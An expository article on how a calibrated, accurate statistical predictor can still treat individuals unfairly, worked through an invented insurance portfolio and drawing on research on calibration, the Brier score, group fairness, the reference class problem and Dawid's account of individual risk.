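# Aggregate accuracy and fairness to individuals in statistical prediction

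## What a statistical prediction reports

A statistical prediction about a person is an estimate drawn from the records of other people. An insurer uses what past customers cost it to estimate what a new one will cost. Banks make similar estimates about borrowers, and some courts make them about people awaiting trial. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists hiring, child-welfare screening and welfare eligibility among the other uses.

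Statisticians judge a predictor, the rule or program that produces estimates, by its record over many cases. If an insurer's forecasts are good, it receives about as many claims as it expected. But each customer gets one forecast and pays one premium, and may have reason to complain even when total claims match the forecast. Statisticians, computer scientists, philosophers and actuaries (the statisticians of insurance) have all studied how a predictor can be accurate for a population and still treat someone in it unfairly, but they often use different words for the same quantities. A small example is enough to define the terms.

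### A portfolio of 1,000 drivers

Take an invented insurer with 1,000 drivers on its books. Five hundred of them keep their cars in the country, and each has a 5% chance of making a claim in the coming year. The other five hundred keep their cars in the city, and each has a 15% chance. Nobody claims twice, and every claim costs 10,000 euros. In a year that goes exactly as expected, 25 country drivers and 75 city drivers claim, and the insurer pays out one million euros. (A real year would scatter around that, typically by nine or ten claims.)

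These figures are similar in scale to those in real motor insurance. In French liability data that actuaries often use to test methods, the claim frequency is 7.35% a year, or one accident every thirteen to fourteen years of driving. *The Credibility Transformer* (2024) describes this frequency as common in Europe. An invented portfolio has the advantage that its author can set each driver's chance of a claim. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) tests its methods on 500,000 synthetic Swiss drivers because the data set lists a true claim frequency for each of them, from 0.004 to 1.396 a year. Whether real drivers have a true claim frequency is disputed, and inventing drivers who have one does not resolve the dispute.

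Each driver is a *person*, $i$. The insurer knows some *features* of each person, which are facts available before the year begins. In this portfolio the only feature is where the car is parked at night. The *outcome* $y_i$ is 1 if the driver claims during the year and 0 if not. The *score* $s_i$ is the number the predictor computes for the driver from the features, and the insurer reads it as the probability of a claim. Insurers often work with an expected cost instead, which for these drivers is the probability times 10,000 euros. A *group* is any set of people who share some characteristic, such as city drivers, women, or drivers under 25, whether or not the predictor uses that characteristic. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome. It is 5% for the country drivers, 15% for the city drivers, and 10% for the whole portfolio.

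The outcome being predicted is whatever the records capture. A driver who dents a door and pays for the repair herself has had an accident but made no claim. This gap between events and records matters much more in criminal justice. Mitchell and colleagues point out that pretrial tools are meant to predict crime but measure re-arrest, so a group whose members the police arrest more readily will look more criminal in the data than it is. The invented insurer doesn't have this problem, because claims are what it wants to predict.

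Suppose the insurer can choose between two predictors. One, the flat score, ignores the feature and gives everybody 10%. The other, the split score, gives country drivers 5% and city drivers 15%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A score is *calibrated* when, among all the people who receive the value $r$, the share who have the outcome is $r$:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = r) = r \quad \text{for every value } r \text{ in use.}$$

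Both scores pass the check, which gives 25/500 = 0.05 and 75/500 = 0.15 for the split score and 100/1,000 = 0.10 for the flat score.

The condition has to hold at each forecast value separately. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) distinguishes it from overall calibration, a weaker requirement that only the average forecast match the overall frequency. If an insurer mixed up its files and gave 15% to the country drivers and 5% to the city drivers, its forecasts would still average 10% and meet the weaker requirement, but only 5% of the people it scored at 15% would claim.

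Predictors of very different quality can pass even the stricter test. Dawid imagines a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster there who announces 50% every evening is calibrated. So is a forecaster with a crystal ball, who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right. The first forecaster and the flat score both lack *discrimination*, which in statistics is a neutral term for the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

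The usual measure of aggregate accuracy responds to both properties. It is the *Brier score*, which despite its name is a mark for the predictor and has nothing to do with the score a person receives. It is the mean squared distance between scores and outcomes, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

- Flat score: (100 × 0.9² + 900 × 0.1²) / 1,000 = 0.09.
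- Split score: (25 × 0.95² + 475 × 0.05² + 75 × 0.85² + 425 × 0.15²) / 1,000 = 0.0875.

The split score is exactly right about every driver, by construction, and all it has gained is 0.0025. Why so little? If a driver's chance of a claim is $q$ and the score is $s$, the squared error to expect is

$$q(1-q) + (s-q)^2.$$

The first term is the error due to luck. It is 0.0475 for a country driver and 0.1275 for a city driver, an average of 0.0875, and no score based on the drivers' chances can remove it. The second term is the penalty for giving the driver the wrong score. The flat score is off by five percentage points for every driver, so its penalty is 0.05², or 0.0025.

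That penalty is zero only when $s = q$, so a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to announce anything except the probability he believes. Glenn Brier designed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to mark weather forecasts without tempting forecasters to hedge or play the system. His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern yes-or-no figure. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, while announcing a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

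*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) collects the mistakes that clinical researchers tend to make with this measure. A mark of zero requires every score to be 0 or 1 and every outcome to match, which in practice more likely points to an error than to a perfect model. Marks from different populations are not comparable, since a predictor that knew every true chance would expect 0.0875 on the 1,000 drivers and 0.25 on a thousand fair coins. A low mark also does not prove calibration. If an insurer scored all its drivers at zero and a hundred of them made claims that year, its mark would be 0.10, hardly worse than the flat score's 0.09, even though it had treated those claims as impossible.

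Statisticians divide a mark into parts to see which property is responsible for it. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes it as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty that would remain if everyone got the base rate. For the split score, that is 0 − 0.0025 + 0.09. Resin applies this method to image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. One popular repair for miscalibration puts raw scores into bins and replaces each with the frequency observed in its bin. On a standard set of pictures in ten categories, a version of this repair cut the miscalibration term to a seventh of its former size but made the predictions considerably worse overall. The Brier score more than doubled, and the share of pictures put in the wrong category rose from about 5% to 11%.

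### From a score to a decision

A score affects people only when someone acts on it. Suppose the insurer can send a driver on a course that costs 1,000 euros and reliably prevents that year's claim. For a driver with score $s$, the course saves 10,000 × $s$ euros on average, so it saves more than it costs when the score is above 10%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the general method. The decision-maker derives a *threshold* from the gains and losses of right and wrong decisions, then acts on everyone whose score reaches it. With the split score and a threshold of 10%, the insurer flags every city driver and no country driver. Without the course, the year would have gone as follows.

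| | Claim | No claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 425 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the rule flags: 425/900, or 47%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule misses: 25/100, or 25%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 75/500, or 15%. These measures are easy to confuse because the same 425 drivers are 47% of the 900 who would not have claimed and 85% of the 500 flagged. Error rates group people by outcome, which Mitchell and colleagues connect with the point of view of the people being assessed. Predictive value groups them by the flag, which is all the decision-maker can use at the time.

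Changing the price of the course changes the error rates, even though every score stays the same. At 400 euros the threshold drops to 4% and everybody goes, so the false positive rate is 100% and the false negative rate is zero. At 2,000 euros the threshold is 20% and nobody goes, so the false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 100%.

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) therefore places unfairness in the decision, since the rule for using an estimate determines whether someone gets a loan. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) likewise holds that calling a tool "unfair" is often shorthand for saying that it is liable to produce unfair outcomes once people use it to make decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some scholars resist separating prediction from decision so sharply and want to assess an algorithm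 together with its likely use. They have a point, because the score limits which decisions are possible. An insurer with only the flat score cannot treat city and country drivers differently, whatever threshold it picks.

A price is also a decision, though it needs no threshold. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, uses pure premiums, which cover the expected loss but not expenses or profit. The pure premium is 500 euros in the country and 1,500 in the city on the split score, and 1,000 euros for everyone on the flat score. Either tariff brings in the million euros the insurer needs. Where prices differ, Wüthrich wants them calibrated, so that the people paying each price cover their own losses on average, but he exempts schemes that are egalitarian by design. An insurer could know that its city drivers claim three times as often and still charge everyone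 1,000 euros.

### One driver, one year

All of these quantities, from the base rate to the Brier score, are averages or shares over a set of people. Mitchell and colleagues explain that such an average adds up decisions as if each could be judged separately, and counts everyone alike, so that refusing a loan for a degree weighs the same as refusing one for a holiday home.

A city driver who gets a bill for 1,500 euros wants to know whether 15% is right for her in particular, and the coming year will not tell her. If she makes no claim, the score could still be right, since 425 of the 500 drivers in her group were going to make none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a risk score of 0.7 for reoffending may be accurate even if the person never reoffends. If she does make a claim, that doesn't show whether the score was right either. *Reconciling Individual Probability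 Forecasts* (2022) notes that each person yields at most one outcome, so there is no direct way to measure an individual probability. Hoessly says much the same of patients, whose doctors see whether the event happened but can compare predicted risks only with averages over similar patients.

Calibration does not fill the gap, because it is a property of the whole group of people who receive the same number. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) and, for medical diagnosis, *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) both warn that it guarantees nothing about a single case. In the invented portfolio, her chance is 15% because the example stipulates it, but a real insurer has no such stipulation to rely on.

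Her complaint could mean three things. She could be asking only about herself, namely what an average over city drivers leaves open about her, and whether she has a risk of her own that the score could get right, beyond the frequency in the group the insurer puts her in (her *reference class*). Dawid asks this about a man called Sam and his risk of dying within twelve months, and finds the question much harder than it looks.

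Or she might compare herself with the country drivers. With the threshold at 10%, the insurer flags all 425 city drivers who would never have claimed and none of the 475 such drivers in the country, although the score is calibrated in both places. Can a predictor equalise those error rates and stay calibrated in each group? Researchers have named three kinds of equality that one might ask for between groups: independence, separation and sufficiency. It matters which of them can hold at the same time.

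She might instead accept that 15% is correct and still object to the bill. The thousand drivers will together cost a million euros, and somebody has to decide whether her share is 1,500 euros or 1,000.

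## How a calibrated score can misjudge individuals

The flat score gives each of the 500 country drivers a figure of 10%, double the true one, and gives each city driver a figure that is a third too low. It is calibrated all the same, because the five points too many for a country driver make up for the five points too few for a city driver. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, write the condition for premiums. If $\mu(X)$ is the best estimate of a customer's cost from the features $X$, and $\pi(X)$ is the price, then

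$$E[\mu(X) - \pi(X) \mid \pi(X) = p] = 0 \quad \text{for every price } p.$$

The pricing errors have to cancel among people who pay the same price. Nothing in the condition limits how large they are.

When prices are calibrated, customers at one price don't steadily subsidize customers at another. Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, calls this the core of risk classification in insurance. But when an insurer charges everyone the same price, some customers can still subsidize others. At a flat premium of 1,000 euros, the country drivers together pay 250,000 euros a year more than they cost the insurer, and the extra money goes toward claims in the city.

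Anyone who sorted the drivers by parking place would see the error at once, but the usual practice is to sort them by score. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, trace this habit partly to weather forecasting, where the people who evaluated forecasts had only the forecasts and the weather, not the information behind the forecasts. They treat grouping by score as one choice among many. Some grouping is unavoidable, because most data sets contain at most a few people with any given combination of features.

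### The part of the Brier score that calibration fixes

The split score's mark is better than the flat score's by only 0.0025, or less than 3%. In a portfolio of this size, chance alone typically changes either mark by about 0.007 from year to year, nearly three times the gap. An insurer that ran both scores on the same drivers would find that the split score had the better mark in almost every year, but an insurer with only the flat score would see a mark around 0.09 and have no reason to suspect a problem.

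The reason lies in how the mark breaks down. Take all the people who share a score. Their average squared error is the variance of their outcomes plus the squared gap between the score and the share who have the outcome. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) credits this step to Sanders and then applies the law of total variance, by which the average variance within the score groups equals the total variance minus the variance between them. The result is

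$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{E\big[(S - E[Y \mid S])^2\big]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid S]\big)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where $E[Y \mid S]$ is the share who have the outcome among people with the same score. These are the miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty of Resin's version, under their older names. Reliability, confusingly, is a penalty, so a perfectly reliable score has a reliability of zero.

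| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 10% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0900 |
| Split: 5% country, 15% city | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.0875 |
| Split, with the files mixed up | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.0975 |

Calibration corrects only the first column, the reliability penalty. The insurer that mixed up its files has the worst mark of the three, but it can recover the split score by replacing each figure with the claim frequency among the drivers who received it. The same correction does not improve the flat score, which has no reliability penalty. Wüthrich gives the extreme example of a price equal to each customer's actual claim plus a small constant. These prices are not calibrated, because every one is wrong, but they predict claims far better than the portfolio average, which is calibrated. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition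 of Proper Scores* (2008) observes that reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative.

### Calibration within groups

Requiring calibration within each group may not protect individuals. Suppose the thousand drivers are also split into two groups of 500, A and B, each half country and half city. The insurer scores drivers in A by where they park but gives everyone in B a score of 10%. If it accepts only drivers who score under 8%, it rejects everyone in B.

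| Drivers | Score | Share who claim | Insurer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, country (250) | 5% | 5% | accepts |
| A, city (250) | 15% | 15% | refuses |
| B, country and city (500) | 10% | 10% | refuses |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the insurer covers half of A and nobody in B. It turns away 250 country drivers in B who carry the same risk as the 250 drivers it accepts in A, which looks like a clear breach of the duty to treat like people alike. Calibration on many groups at once would prevent this if the country drivers in B were one of those groups.

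The Brier score for the whole portfolio is 0.08875, halfway between the Brier scores for the flat score and the split score. It would be exactly the same if the insurer swapped the two groups, giving B the split score and A the flat one, so you can't tell from it which group has the flat score.

Coarse scores can also help the group that gets them. With the threshold at 12%, the insurer would accept all of B and only half of A. The effect depends on whether the group's average falls above or below the threshold.

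*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, describes a hypothetical bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants. Within any one zip code, black and white applicants default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live in zip codes where defaults are common. The bank therefore scores people by zip code and ignores their incomes and credit histories. Its scores are calibrated for both races, and it can cite them to refuse nearly every black applicant, including many it would have accepted had it looked at their finances. Economists would call this taste-based discrimination, because the bank loses money to avoid dealing with certain people. Redlining, now illegal in the United States, worked in much the same way.

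*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes how an official could favour a group by using less information about its members. The official wants to release every white defendant but must detain anyone, of any race, whose risk score is above 30%. In each race, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but scores every white defendant at 20%. Defendants scored at 20% reoffend at the same rate whatever their race, so the scores are calibrated, yet the official detains the black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants.

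A designer can also manipulate risk categories by setting the cut-off for "high risk" lower for one group than for another. The categories may still be calibrated, but judges who rely on them will detain some people in the first group and release people in the other who are just as risky.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also tried pooling on real records from Broward County, Florida. They took risk estimates for black defendants, merged larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk people, and assigned everyone in a set its average risk. The detention threshold stayed at 25%. Once black and white defendants had equal false positive rates, the scores for black defendants were barely better than random. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the scores ranked the pair correctly 57% of the time, down from 76% before pooling. The black defendants whom the rule still detained were no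 longer the riskiest, and Corbett-Davies and Goel describe them as "simply unlucky".

An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether a designer left out useful information, according to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. If someone adds random noise to one group's true risks and then fits a standard model to the result, the new scores cluster around the group's average and remain calibrated. They are indistinguishable from scores produced in good faith from poor data. The paper found no evidence that any organisation had done this on purpose, but carelessness can have the same effect. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool used in Broward County, had scores that were calibrated across race, yet the paper's own standard model, fitted to the county's records, was slightly more accurate. It ranked violent reoffenders above other defendants in 75% of pairs, against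 73% for COMPAS. To find out what a designer left out, an auditor has to examine the inputs.

### Why calibrated scores crowd towards the average

In all these examples the coarse scores lie closer together than the risks they stand for. This is a general fact about calibrated scores, and actuaries have a theorem for it. Let $\mu(X)$ be the best prediction from the features, which for the drivers is 5% or 15%. A score $s$ computed from the same features is calibrated exactly when

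$$s = E[\mu(X) \mid s],$$

so each calibrated score is the average of the best predictions for all the people who receive it. Now take any convex function $\psi$, one whose graph curves upwards, as the square does. Jensen's inequality states that $\psi$ of an average is never more than the average of $\psi$, and therefore

$$E[\psi(s)] = E\big[\psi\big(E[\mu(X) \mid s]\big)\big] \le E[\psi(\mu(X))].$$

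This is the core of Wüthrich's 2022 proof that the best prediction dominates every other calibrated score in *convex order*. Denuit and colleagues explain this more plainly: the two have the same mean, and the other score is less dispersed. If $\psi$ is the square, the inequality compares variances. The flat score has a variance of zero, the scores for A and B together have 0.00125, and the split score has 0.0025. These variances are also the scores' resolutions, because $E[Y \mid S] = S$ for a calibrated score. The best prediction therefore has the lowest Brier score that the features allow.

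This is mostly good news for an actuary. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) derives the related result that a calibrated predictor varies less than the outcomes themselves. Denuit and colleagues interpret the two results together as a protection against overfitting, which is treating noise in past records as real differences between customers. For example, a calibrated score computed from parking places cannot put a driver below 5% or above 15%.

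The people who may lose by it are those far from the average. Someone whose best prediction is the lowest in the portfolio will get either the right figure or one that is too high, and never one that is too low. For the person at the top it is the other way round. (In the middle, the error can go in either direction.)

A calibrated score can also be much further off for some people than for others. Suppose that ten drivers all score 10%, and that the best prediction is 11% for nine of them and 1% for the tenth, who hardly drives. The score is calibrated, but it is one percentage point too low for nine drivers and ten times too high for the other. Averaged over the ten, these errors add 0.0009 to the Brier score, about a third of what the flat score adds for the original portfolio. So a predictor can be badly wrong about a few unusual people and still have a better Brier score than one that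 is moderately wrong about everybody.

The theorem also does not identify one calibrated score as the natural one, and Wüthrich remarks that there are typically many. Even with only the four kinds of driver in the example (country and city, in A and in B), ten different scores are calibrated for the whole portfolio, and four of those are also calibrated inside A and inside B. Two of these four scores give a country driver in B 5%, and the other two give 10%.

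### If no better information was available

The insurer might reply that it has wronged nobody, because it had no better information. If no one recorded where B's drivers park, nobody could have picked out the country drivers. The best prediction from the features the insurer has is then 10%, and there is no sharper calibrated score that it ought to have used.

This defence of the forecaster seems right when it is true, but it is often less true than it sounds. Denuit and colleagues say insurers work with two premiums. The technical premium is the most accurate estimate the company can make, which it uses internally to work out what each customer is worth. The commercial premium is what customers pay, and it generally drops some of the features or uses them more coarsely. Such a company has the better information and has chosen, for good reasons or bad, not to base its prices on it.

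In other cases nobody has the information yet, but somebody could get it. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) cites earlier arguments that discrimination can come from predicting less well for some people than for others, and that the remedy is to collect more data. Collecting data costs money, and Corbett-Davies and Goel want policymakers to weigh the expense against the benefit to every group. They give the example of criminal histories, which are more complete when gathered from several jurisdictions. They add that a short list of features often provides most of the predictive power. Where that is so, cost is a good objection, since an expensive search would change few scores. The objection is weak in the case of A and B, where the insurer need only ask B's drivers the question it has already asked A's.

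The reply also explains only the score. Missing information is why all of B's drivers have the same score, but the insurer chose to refuse 500 people because of it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* suggests reducing the harm from unavoidable errors, for instance by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. An insurer could similarly offer B's drivers a trial period.

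Better information would not benefit everyone in B. If the insurer used the score to set premiums rather than to refuse people, B's city drivers would pay 1,000 euros under the flat score and 1,500 under the detailed one.

Even if the parking places really are unknown and nobody is to blame, the score is wrong about the country driver in B, because the invented portfolio stipulates that her figure is 5%. For a real driver, that figure would be the claim frequency of country drivers as a group, and a question about mileage or eyesight would divide the group again. Denuit and colleagues do assign every policyholder a true mean, and the best prediction is only an average of these means, but they call the true mean unobserved and "purely conceptual". If a real driver has no such number, it is not clear what the flat score got wrong about her.

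## Whether a person has a probability of their own

A real insurer has only its records, which may support several figures for the same person. Suppose they show that 15% of city drivers make a claim in a year, and 7% of drivers over sixty. A sixty-four-year-old city driver belongs to both groups, and the insurer has had too few customers like her to work out a separate frequency. The records don't establish whether her chance of a claim is 15%, 7%, or neither. If she says that a score of 15% is wrong about her, she seems to assume that some other figure would be right.

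### The reference class problem

John Venn discussed cases like this in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). Both statistics could be true, but a doctor deciding whether to send John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, to Madeira would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one he used. In the twentieth century Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, called this the problem of the reference class. To give the probability of a single event, we have to put the event in a class, and it usually belongs to many classes with different frequencies.

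Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem for those who, like Reichenbach, define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other accounts of probability have it as well. On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which an event happens, but someone has to decide what the cases are. Two tosses of a coin make three cases if you count heads and four if you also note the order, so the chance of two heads is either a third or a quarter. On the subjective account, a probability is a person's degree of belief. If people may believe anything, they don't have to choose a reference class, but then it is unclear why their beliefs should guide decisions. Hájek calls accounts that avoid the problem this way "no-theory" theories.

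Philosophers of medicine have had much the same argument. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller has misidentified the problem, which is to decide what objective considerations such a belief should be based on.

Hájek separates two reference class problems. The metaphysical problem is whether any of the competing figures is *the* probability of the event, and the epistemic problem is which figure to use. He thinks the metaphysical problem disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional. The driver's chance is 15% given that she parks in the city and 7% given that she is over sixty. These figures are consistent, just as she can be tall for her family and short for her basketball team. On this view,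 no unconditional probability exists for the insurer to have missed. Hájek concedes that the epistemic problem remains, because the insurer still has to choose one figure to set her premium.

### The narrowest class with reliable data

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This sensible advice explains why the split score is better than the flat one, because city drivers are a narrower class than drivers, and 500 of them are enough for reliable statistics. But it does not settle which class to use for the sixty-four-year-old. Neither city drivers nor drivers over sixty are a narrower class than the other, since each contains people the other leaves out. Reichenbach saw this and proposed gathering data on the overlap. An insurer can do that over the next ten years, but it has to set her premium now.

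The two halves of the rule also conflict, because a narrower class contains fewer drivers and so gives a less reliable rate. If the long-run rate is 15%, the frequency in a given year will typically miss it by about 1.6 percentage points among 500 drivers and by eight points among twenty. About one time in twenty-five, none of the twenty will claim. The rule doesn't specify how much error is acceptable, which presumably depends on how the insurer means to use the figure. "Narrowest" also can't be taken literally, because city drivers whose surnames begin with K are a narrower class than city drivers. The insurer has to limit itself to relevant facts, but it needs the data it is short of to find out which ones are relevant.

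A rival company that asks about mileage will have a different narrowest class for the same woman, and so a different figure. Two companies with different evidence may reasonably reach different estimates, so this is no objection to the rule as advice. But it counts heavily against the idea that the rule finds a number that belongs to her. Hájek calls the prospects "dim" for any theory of the right reference class, including this rule and Rudolf Carnap's recommendation to use one's total evidence.

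### From the group to the person

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid thinks the figure came from the website of a genetic-testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by the age of 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. He asks what could justify treating a frequency in a group as one woman's risk.

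The psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that when a tool predicts violence, the group's figure applies to the individual with a much wider margin of error. They illustrated this with a card game that a player wins three times in four. They calculated that the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time over 10,000 deals, between 66% and 82% over a hundred deals, and between 12% and 99% on a single deal. Dawid rejects the last interval because the player's success rate on one deal will be either 0% or 100%, and no range in between describes that. With a fair deck, the chance of winning a deal is 75% however few deals there are. Assigning a probability to a person is harder than assigning one to a deal of cards because nobody knows which group's rate applies to that person.

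For a frequentist, a group's frequency applies to a member when all the cases are repeated trials under identical conditions. Tosses of one coin come close to that. Dawid wants to know the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months, but other people's cases are not close to being repeated trials of Sam's, because no one else shares all his characteristics.

A subjectivist can manage with less. Suppose you are about to learn the exam results of a long series of students, and you have no reason to tell one from another, so that you would give any sequence of passes and failures the same probability in whatever order it came. Statisticians call such a series *exchangeable*. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that you must then expect the failure rate to settle at some limit $p$, and that your probability for any particular sequence of $n$ results with $k$ failures is

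$$P = \int_0^1 p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\, dF(p),$$

where $F$ describes your uncertainty about $p$. In other words, you are reasoning as if every student had the same unknown chance of failing. If someone told you the value of $p$ and nothing else, you should adopt it for each of them. The students need not really be alike. Some may be brilliant and others hopeless, as long as you cannot tell which.

This gives the individual a figure, but new information can make it unusable. Once you learn that a student called Karl is unusually bright, you can no longer use the overall failure rate for him, even though you still believe it. Even without that information, more than one rate could apply to Karl. Suppose he fails 10% of his other exams, while 40% of the other students fail Statistics. If the students are exchangeable to you and so are the exams, either rate would be the right one to adopt for Karl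 in Statistics if it were all you knew. Mathematicians have found a way to combine the two kinds of evidence in principle, but Dawid describes it as highly non-trivial to carry out.

Dawid objects to defining Karl's true risk of failing Statistics as how often he would fail if he took it again and again. His example is an urn that starts with one red and one green ball. Each ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. The draws are exchangeable, so the share of reds will settle at some limit, but every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The limit depends on the luck of the early draws. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is already two thirds. So the long-run share cannot have been the chance of red on the first draw, which was a half. Similarly, if failing an exam makes a student lose confidence, the long-run failure rate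 will depend partly on how the earlier attempts went. The same may be true of a criminal career, where each offence can make the next more likely.

Dawid uses the term "deep" risk for the hypothetical limit that the figure for Sam would approach as the insurer added facts about him, such as his age, smoking, diet and exercise. He sees little evidence that this limit exists, and evidence would be hard to collect, because each added fact leaves fewer people who match Sam, until only Sam is left. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the air and the table might make the chance of heads 0 or 1. Dawid suspects that nobody who talks of deep risk wants to include that much detail, but he doesn't know of a principled place to stop.

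Some philosophers hold that a person's chance is a physical property, like arsenic's tendency to poison whoever swallows it. Karl Popper called such chances *propensities*. If they exist, each person has a probability of their own. But Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure a propensity except through frequencies, which again requires choosing a group. He accepts that frequencies among similar people are useful. He calls them *individualized* risks to distinguish them from individual risk, which nobody knows how to define.

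### From forecasts to frequencies

Dawid then works in the opposite direction. He starts with a forecaster who gives each person a probability, by whatever means, and asks how far the outcomes restrict those probabilities. Calibration at each forecast value restricts them very little, as the forecaster who says 50% every evening showed. But if wet and dry days alternate, anyone can expose that forecaster by checking only every second day. Forecasts pass Dawid's strictest test if they match the frequency of rain in every selection of cases that uses the information the forecaster had, such as all the Tuesdays that followed two wet days.

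This test has a remarkable consequence. If two forecasters work from the same information, and both sets of forecasts $p_k$ and $q_k$ pass, then

$$p_k - q_k \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty.$$

In the long run, only one set of forecasts is right for a given body of information. For example, one well-known tool for predicting violence puts offenders in nine categories. If a forecaster knows only an offender's category, the right forecast is the actual reoffending rate in that category. In this case, at least, the group's rate is the correct figure for each person in it, and two forecasters cannot reasonably disagree about it.

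A forecast of 40% is correct only relative to the information it is based on. A better-informed forecaster's figures for the people given 40% will vary, but they will average 40%. A strict determinist can accept this too. On that view, every forecast would be 0% or 100% with complete information, and most would lie in between with less.

Even with complete information, the result would not give the driver a probability of her own, because it concerns an infinite sequence. You could change the forecasts for any finite number of people, including her, and the sequence would usually still pass the test. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the right forecasts, and mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee forecasts that pass however events turn out. Since the test treats the population as a single sequence, rearranging a complicated set of cases, such as students who resit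 several exams, can produce conflicting requirements.

Dawid tentatively concludes that "there are no such things" as objective risks for individuals. If asked for the risk that a prisoner called Cain would commit a violent act on parole, he would consider everything he knew about Cain and others, and state the odds at which he would bet. He thinks other people should take his figure seriously if his forecasts had matched outcomes across a suitable range of tests, but should not ask how close it was to Cain's objective risk.

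Dawid also sees a case for deliberately using less information. The more a forecaster takes into account, the harder it is to show that the forecasts are good, so a court might prefer a few simple facts and well-tested figures. The law could even specify which facts to use. A prisoner might then appeal because the list left out something relevant to his case, though Dawid would put the burden of proof on the prisoner.

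### What Emily's score means

Even if people have no risk of their own, one might still want a score to give a judge the same information about everyone assigned that score. Writers on algorithmic fairness often claim that calibration within groups achieves this, and Brian Hedden and Robert Long both rely on the idea when they defend calibration. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Lily Hu (2024) argues that this claim rests on a mistake about reference classes.

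1. Calibration within groups is a fact about frequencies in groups. It might be, for instance, that 80% of the white people who score 8 out of 10 have the outcome.
2. Anyone who says that an 8 means the same for everybody is using that frequency to decide what to believe about one person with an 8.
3. This step is sound only if the group is the right reference class for the person. Merely belonging to the group is not enough.
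4. Real people belong to many groups, and unless a predictor is perfect, its scores will be calibrated in some of them and not in others.
5. Defenders of the claim give no argument that the groups they have checked are the right classes, and these would have to be right for everyone. If race were the right class for every person, then learning somebody's age or disability should never change the estimate.

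Calibration within race, or within any short list of groups, does not guarantee that two people's scores mean the same thing. Hu gives the example of eight equal-sized groups in which everyone has a score of 8.

| Race | Age | Sex | Score | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | Male | 8 | 80% |
| Black | 35 | Female | 8 | 80% |
| Black | 20 | Male | 8 | 100% |
| Black | 20 | Female | 8 | 60% |
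| White | 35 | Male | 8 | 100% |
| White | 35 | Female | 8 | 60% |
| White | 20 | Male | 8 | 90% |
| White | 20 | Female | 8 | 70% |

The share is 80% among black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, and in each combination of race and age. But it is 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. Emily is a white 20-year-old woman, so the meaning of her 8 depends on which of these facts the judge considers. Her chance is 80% as a white person or as a 20-year-old, and 67.5% as a woman. It is 65% as a white woman or as a 20-year-old woman, and 70% when the judge considers all three facts.

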